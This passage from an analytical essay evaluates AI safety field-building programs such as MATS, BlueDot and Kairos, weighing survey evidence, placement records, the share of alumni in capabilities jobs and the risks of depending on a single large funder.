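| 80,000 Hours | 66 (20%) | 125 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 (12%) | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 (11%) | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 (4%) | 60 |

Most counts would rise when respondents see a list, because the items on it no longer compete with answers like "my partner". But the count for university groups rose by only 10%, while the count for 80,000 Hours nearly doubled and Open Philanthropy's more than quadrupled. Open Philanthropy's own score again seems to depend on whether people see its name, which is a good reason to prefer the unprompted figures.

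Those figures have problems too. Bergal warned that the team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building. People referred by a university group or fellowship are more likely than most people in the field to credit it. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey, which may have brought its grantees to mind. The team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but Bergal didn't publish any corrected figures.

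The results are also old. They mostly capture influences from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal advised against treating them as current. Only six people named MATS and five named BlueDot's online course, though both organizations are now major grantees. The survey therefore provides little evidence about much of what the team funds today. It is better evidence about university groups, although many of those were EA groups and newer ones often focus on AI safety.

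Grantees have nevertheless started to cite the survey. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses it as evidence that field-building works, and says "over 60%" of people credited a specific field-building project. Bergal's figure was 60%, and it counted only things the team funded. A count of all field-building projects might well be higher, but Bergal didn't publish one. 80,000 Hours has a stake in these results, since it was one of the most commonly named influences and the team funds it. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours General Support (October 2023)* lists two grants worth $4.25 million under this program. The guide also thanks Bergal for feedback on a draft.

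### Nine career stories

Bergal couldn't share what survey respondents had written, so she asked some people whose work she considered high-impact how they had come to do it. She published nine accounts, most of which combine quotations with summaries written by the AI model Claude. She called the selection somewhat cherry-picked. Two of the nine people work for Coefficient Giving, and a third, Ryan Kidd, runs MATS.

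The stories are most useful for showing how a program can change someone's plans. Often a program introduced a newcomer to someone who offered them their next opportunity. At a small retreat in 2022, Max Nadeau met a researcher who offered him a teaching job at a machine learning bootcamp. He had planned to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed six weeks, and the job led to an internship at Redwood Research. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, said that students in Harvard's AI safety group kept pushing him to apply for things.

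Money and time mattered more to Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Personal grants removed worries about whether the work was financially responsible, and MATS gave Hobbhahn time to develop a research agenda and find Apollo's first staff. Hobbhahn said Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS.

Other accounts describe smaller effects. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people in Oxford who cared about AI safety had sped things up by about six months. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. A call with 80,000 Hours helped, but Nanda already knew some of the people it suggested talking to. Nanda also credited a Harry Potter fan novel by Yudkowsky, a summer camp, the Cambridge EA group and a series of internships, and it's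 hard to say which of these were necessary.

### The people who aren't in the data

Rose described the 2020 results as primarily data about success stories. They contain very little about people who started toward this work and gave up, or who might have started if approached differently. The 2023 survey has the same gap because the team again looked for people who were already in the field or likely to join it.

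It is hard to learn about harm from the 2020 survey, because anyone whom a group had put off completely wouldn't have been in the sample. Negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few items. Respondents were at least willing to criticize, since they reported negative feelings and effects more often for organizations and writing linked to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, even though some of these also had high net scores.

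In an appendix to the 2026 essay, Bergal listed ways capacity building can do harm, including misrepresenting important ideas, alienating potential allies and empowering people who make things worse. She gave Sam Bankman-Fried's actions as an example of the field's substantial harms. Asking people what helped their careers would reveal almost none of this. Bergal bases her view that the good has outweighed the harm on a broader judgment about the field's history.

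### From influences to added people

Some of the 82 people who named a university group would have found the field anyway, through a friend or a book, and others were already looking for a way in. An estimate of how many people the groups added is therefore 82 times the share who would never have entered without them.

If that share is one quarter, the groups added about 20 of the 82. If it is one half, they added 41, and if it is 10%, the figure 80,000 Hours uses in a rough calculation about BlueDot's courses, they added about eight. Nobody has measured the share for university groups. In 2020, Rose and Zabel asked whether another event could have had a similar effect, but impact points aren't reduced for people who said yes.

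The groups may still have helped the other 62 people by getting them started sooner. If each started six months earlier, as Brewer guessed she did, that would add 31 years of work. Twenty extra people with 20-year careers would add 400 years. The groups' total value therefore depends mostly on how many extra people they brought into the field, which the surveys don't show.

You also can't add these estimates across programs. Someone who needed both a student group and a call with 80,000 Hours to join the field would count twice, once for each program.

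The survey and the available spending figures give only a poor estimate of what each added person cost. Habryka guessed that university groups received around $5 million a year between 2020 and early 2023, or about $16 million in total. Dividing that by the 20 added people gives $800,000 each. But the money paid for university groups in general, while the 20 people come only from those who were invited to take the survey and answered. If the team had surveyed twice as many people and found the same pattern, the figure would have halved without any change in the groups. Some respondents had also joined their group before 2020, and some students from 2020 to early 2023 weren't yet far enough along for the team to survey.

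Habryka made a similar calculation using mentions per million dollars, in which Lightcone came out slightly ahead of 80,000 Hours, and called it an abuse of numbers. The team's 2020 estimates of the cost per weighted impact point, which Habryka also published, were about $9 for SPARC, a summer program for high-school students, $88 for 80,000 Hours, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. SPARC's figure excludes the value of time given by volunteers, who did most of the work. These estimates can help a funder compare programs, but they can't be converted into a cost per person, because a point measures how helpful someone found a program and how valuable the advisers thought that person's career was. To calculate a cost per person, a program would need to follow everyone it reached in a given year, add up what it spent on them, and find a similar group it didn't reach.

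## What grantees' records show and what critics dispute

None of the main AI safety training programs appears to have published a comparison of its participants with similar people it didn't train. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) checked the public claims of 17 programs, including several that the team funds. Two programs gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the 17.

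Most programs publish something about what happened to their participants. The table covers MATS, BlueDot and Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 that supports university groups and runs SPAR, a remote research mentorship program. None of these results has a comparison group.

| Record | People covered | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 report | 72 alumni | 49% employed or interning in AI alignment or control; 29% doing alignment research independently | Survey with a 46% response rate |
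| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 alumni | About 64% of the 106 from cohort 4 onward had published since the program | Opt-in survey, no response rate |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 342 people | 123 working about full-time on AI safety by early 2024, up from 18 | Online search and a survey |
| BlueDot, current claim | Over 10,000 alumni | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | Not explained |
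| Kairos, 2026 | Everyone in its program records | About 80 in full-time AI safety jobs | Online search, checked by hand |

### Where participants end up

MATS tells applicants that 80% of the people who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. The 2024 survey gave a similar total of 78% (49% plus 29%), but more than half of the alumni didn't answer it. If none of the alumni who didn't answer worked on alignment, the share for all alumni would have been only 36%. The actual share was almost certainly higher, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

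The 2025 survey has the same weakness. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the answers as an upper limit on what the program achieves. The survey is more useful for showing how MATS helps. Alumni most often credited better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). New skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger résumé may only help one candidate beat another.

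Thomas-Walters thought the most important finding in the 2024 report was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway, though they may still have needed the mentor. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get strong people into the field sooner. He noted that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Counting "possibly" sets a low bar, and only 24% said that MATS had sped up a publication by a month or more.

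BlueDot Impact provides less detail about its 25% figure. Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no description of the method. BlueDot's older figures for its 2022 alignment course are much more detailed. Of the 105 people who had newly entered the field by early 2024, 85 already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believed most of them wouldn't have entered the field without the course.

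The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. If it added 20 people to the field, each cost roughly £7,500, which is very cheap. But ChatGPT came out during those two years and drew in many people who had never thought about AI safety, and the estimate excludes the cost of any later fellowships these graduates took. BlueDot had turned down about 100 applicants for the same course, and looking up those applicants as well would have shown how many people entered the field without it.

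Kairos (2026) used an AI agent to look for people from all its past programs, and staff checked each match. It found 80 of them in jobs, but didn't say how many people it had searched for. Thomas-Walters incorrectly described this as a review of around 80 people. SPAR alone expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round, so the success rate could be quite low. Kairos believes it is mainly responsible for a large fraction of the 80 getting jobs, partly because many had been through no other AI safety program.

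Kairos also thinks its most promising participants now start having an impact within 5 to 9 months, down from an earlier estimate of 1 to 3 years. That supports Bergal's reply to people who worry about short timelines, but the new estimate covers only about the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of the student organizers Kairos supports.

ML4Good, whose bootcamps the team has funded, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had used in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for people who didn't respond and a full cost per outcome. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

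### A comparison the programs could make

Thomas-Walters proposes that selective programs compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed out, checking 18 months later how many in each group work full-time on AI safety. Applicants close to the cutoff should be about equally able, so the program probably accounts for most of any gap between the groups. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Selective programs already have much of the data for it because they score their applicants and reject most of them. They don't need a survey, since most of these jobs are visible on LinkedIn.

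Suppose 75% of applicants just above the admission cutoff were working in the field, compared with 55% of those just below it. A program with 120 participants could truthfully advertise that 90 of them had found such jobs. But if the 20-point gap held for all participants, the program would account for only 24 of those jobs.

One cohort is usually too small for this comparison, so several programs would have to pool their data. Someone who has worked with ML4Good raised the harder problem that a bootcamp with 15 places mostly exists for its three best participants, while the comparison would only measure the effect on the weakest ones admitted. When another commenter asked about exceptional participants, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, and a study at the cutoff wouldn't show how much a program helps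 its strongest participants.

Kidd resisted a different proposal, to admit some applicants at random. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and Kidd didn't want to waste their time when transformative AI might be only a few years away. That is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but not to looking up past applicants.

Even a good comparison of applicants wouldn't show whom employers would have hired otherwise. If a fellowship graduate gets a job that an equally good candidate would have taken, the field hasn't grown. Thomas-Walters found only one organization that came close to addressing this, 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organization to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

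### Jobs in AI capabilities

Some of the people these programs train go on to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. In MATS's 2024 report, 1.4% of respondents had capabilities jobs, while 49% were employed or interning in alignment or control. A commenter on Bergal's essay expressed this as a ratio of 3 people in capabilities for every 100 in safety.

But the 1.4% figure represents only one of 72 people. In a correction, MATS listed three alumni in capabilities work, two of whom had answered too late for the statistics. Counting all three lowers the ratio from about 35 safety jobs per capabilities job to about 12. The category is also unclear, since one of the three worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a large model, at Anthropic, while another described working on "AI safety-boosting startups". Someone from MATS later gave a ratio of 8 to 1, based on longer-term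 career data.

Working from outside the programs, Christopher Clay collected a larger set of careers for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looking up 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, including MATS. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, and about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams, though not everyone outside a safety team works on capabilities. Clay judged by eye what counted as AI safety and could only find people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field may be less likely to do.

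All these ratios look good if a new safety researcher does more to reduce risk than a new capabilities researcher does to increase it. One of Bergal's commenters argued for this with made-up numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a program that sends 500 to each lowers the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1. The person from MATS guessed that one typical safety researcher offsets about 100 capabilities researchers, though 10 would not be unreasonable.

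The calculation fails if safety work helps AI companies move faster. A commenter on Kairos's announcement made this point with another hypothetical. If AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine people working on capabilities, and many people already want the capabilities jobs, then training equal numbers of each might speed the companies up. Another reader, who runs a university group and knows Kairos's programs but doesn't work there, replied that Kairos screens applicants for their motives and also trains people for policy work. The commenter wasn't satisfied and wanted a serious program that encourages people to leave jobs where they make things worse.

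Kidd has acknowledged that AI safety researchers seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety. An alumnus who works on it would still count as a success in a survey of job titles.

The largest possible harm comes from early efforts to get people interested in existential risk. One of Bergal's commenters argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of those efforts. If you count those companies, the commenter wrote, capacity building has probably been "strongly net negative to date", though the commenter wasn't sure they should count.

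Habryka thought this was plausible but not obvious. If you blame capacity building for the labs, you also have to credit it for the benefits of the wider movement. People in that movement worried publicly about AI for years, visibly out of altruism, so others now look to them for ideas about what to do. He thought that might outweigh the harm from speeding AI up.

Habryka complained that some capacity building undermines what the rest has achieved. As a rough test, Habryka asked where a program puts people, and considered it harmful to send them where the incentives favor building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, rather than where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. By this test, a fellowship that places its best graduates at AI companies could do harm even if they all join safety teams. The test also favors Habryka's own organization, Lightcone,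 which runs a discussion forum.

Bergal wasn't persuaded that the field had done net harm by helping to create the labs. She thought that without the field, the world would face the same risks with less awareness of them and little extra time to prepare. She also argued that today's programs can speed up AI far less than earlier efforts may have, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons.

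Her second argument is stronger, since nobody can observe the world without the movement. But it works best for ordinary recruits. A handful of founders started these labs, and one person who started another would barely change an average over hundreds of alumni. The programs' own organizers expect a few exceptional people to produce most of the benefit, and a few people could also produce most of the harm.

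### Researchers and generalists

The programs may also be training the wrong people. In a 2026 review that Thomas-Walters cites, Weronika Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. Żurek thought the field was short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers. If so, placement rates probably overstate the value of adding another junior researcher.

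Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Żurek. The larger programs accept a somewhat higher share. MATS made about 120 offers to 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 5%, and SPAR expects to accept more than 8% of 6,000. These rates overstate the surplus of good candidates, since one person can apply to many programs. SPAR had only 2,400 applications six months earlier, and Kairos says the number of strong applications has grown more slowly than the total.

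Other evidence suggests that finishing a fellowship doesn't always lead straight to a job. Clay found that 11% of fellows did another one afterward, which seemed inefficient. A commenter replied that some people might need six months rather than three to change careers.

Kairos largely agrees with the criticism. In April 2026 it argued that generalists (people who can run organizations, events and operations) had become the field's biggest talent gap. Kairos and Constellation have since run the Generator Residency for them, and MATS has added a track for people who want to found or build organizations. The team's grant to Kairos pays for part of this shift. But Kairos is still expanding SPAR and wants to hire staff to support its mentors.

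Training may not close the gap. Żurek had heard that many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Some of the missing qualifications, such as years of management experience or a wide network in AI safety, are hard to gain in a residency. Thomas-Walters had seen no public test of whether the field lacks people or lacks jobs for them, and suggested measuring how long vacancies stay open and the number of applicants per hire.

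### One large funder

Kairos is an example of how much a grantee can depend on the team. In September 2026 it announced $50 million in funding for two years, all from Coefficient Giving. It had grown from three staff in January to 12 by then, and hopes to have 18 by the end of the year. Kairos thanked the team, and Bergal in particular, for pushing it to be ambitious and "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans.

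That is high praise, but few grantees would complain while announcing a $50 million grant. Habits that help an ambitious founder could also make it harder for a grantee to tell the funder it is wrong. One reader congratulated Kairos but warned that it was taking on too much and might later have to fire people.

The team has also given Kairos influence over smaller grantees. Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy closed the team's funding program for university groups and transferred most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. It had already transferred the EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and said it generally preferred to move small grants programs elsewhere. Student organizers now deal with specialists in student groups, but the money still comes from the same funder, so an organizer who falls out with Kairos may have few other options.

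A commenter on Bergal's essay said that many people considering a new project see capacity building as "not a real career" and fear they couldn't return to their old one. The commenter asked the team to insure people it had encouraged by paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their project failed and they couldn't find another decent job.

Outsiders can't easily check the team's judgment of its grantees. Kidd said Coefficient Giving had done several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. These may well be better than anything MATS has released, since the funder employs many of the people best qualified to judge this work. But one commenter pointed out that a grantmaker deciding between applications isn't an independent evaluator, and another wanted the funder to publish its analyses of grants over $10 million. Kidd would happily fund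 an independent evaluator for AI safety, but thought MATS had an obvious conflict of interest.

In its review of a recent call for career programs, another team at Coefficient Giving said that applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes, and that it was considering a project to set clearer standards. A funder this large could get most of the field to adopt them by asking for the data in applications.

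An organization that depends on one donor can also lose its funding even if the grantmakers who know it best still think its work is good. In 2024 Good Ventures, then by far Open Philanthropy's main donor, decided to leave some areas, and Lightcone was among the grantees affected.

New donors could help, and there may soon be many more. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Only some of that would go to AI safety. Stan pointed out that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much those companies are worth. Donors who hold shares in an AI company might also be reluctant to fund its critics.

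It also matters who decides how to spend the money. Coefficient Giving already distributes hundreds of millions of dollars for other donors. If new donors give through its funds, grantees will depend less on Good Ventures but just as much on the same grantmakers. Grantees would gain more from donors who hire their own staff and sometimes fund projects that Coefficient Giving has turned down.

### Recruiting students

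Political attacks on effective altruism grew in 2026. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had blamed the movement for spreading "doom" about AI, and that critics called the accusation a distraction from the public's growing concern. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the student newspaper *Stanford Review*, alleged that the movement had planned a campaign for a government-mandated AI slowdown, working through a network of political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits.

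When a funder openly pays for both advocacy and student groups, the two can reinforce each other without a secret plan. The question for a university is whether students know who is paying and feel free to disagree.

Kairos now supports more than 100 student organizers each semester, up from 15, and wants to start new groups at top universities. It also reports that more people are making very risky moves into AI safety, such as dropping out of university to do direct work or canvassing for political candidates who care about the issue. Kairos treats this mainly as a sign of urgency and a reason to invest more in young people. A parent or a dean might disagree, especially if a student who drops out can't find one of the jobs that so many fellows are competing for.

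A commenter on Bergal's essay claimed to have met dozens of people who felt pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests. Someone familiar with Kairos replied that it had tried to word its decision emails so that people better suited to other work would consider doing it, without discouraging good candidates who might read too much into a rejection.

The university organizer who defended Kairos said its programs help people think about how their work affects the world, including whether to take safety jobs at AI companies at all. The organizer also praised Kairos for choosing applicants who really care about making AI go well. Such screening is a sensible way to avoid training people for capabilities work, but it also makes a group more ideologically uniform. A program that admitted more skeptics would be easier to defend as education, but more of its graduates would probably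 work on something other than AI safety.
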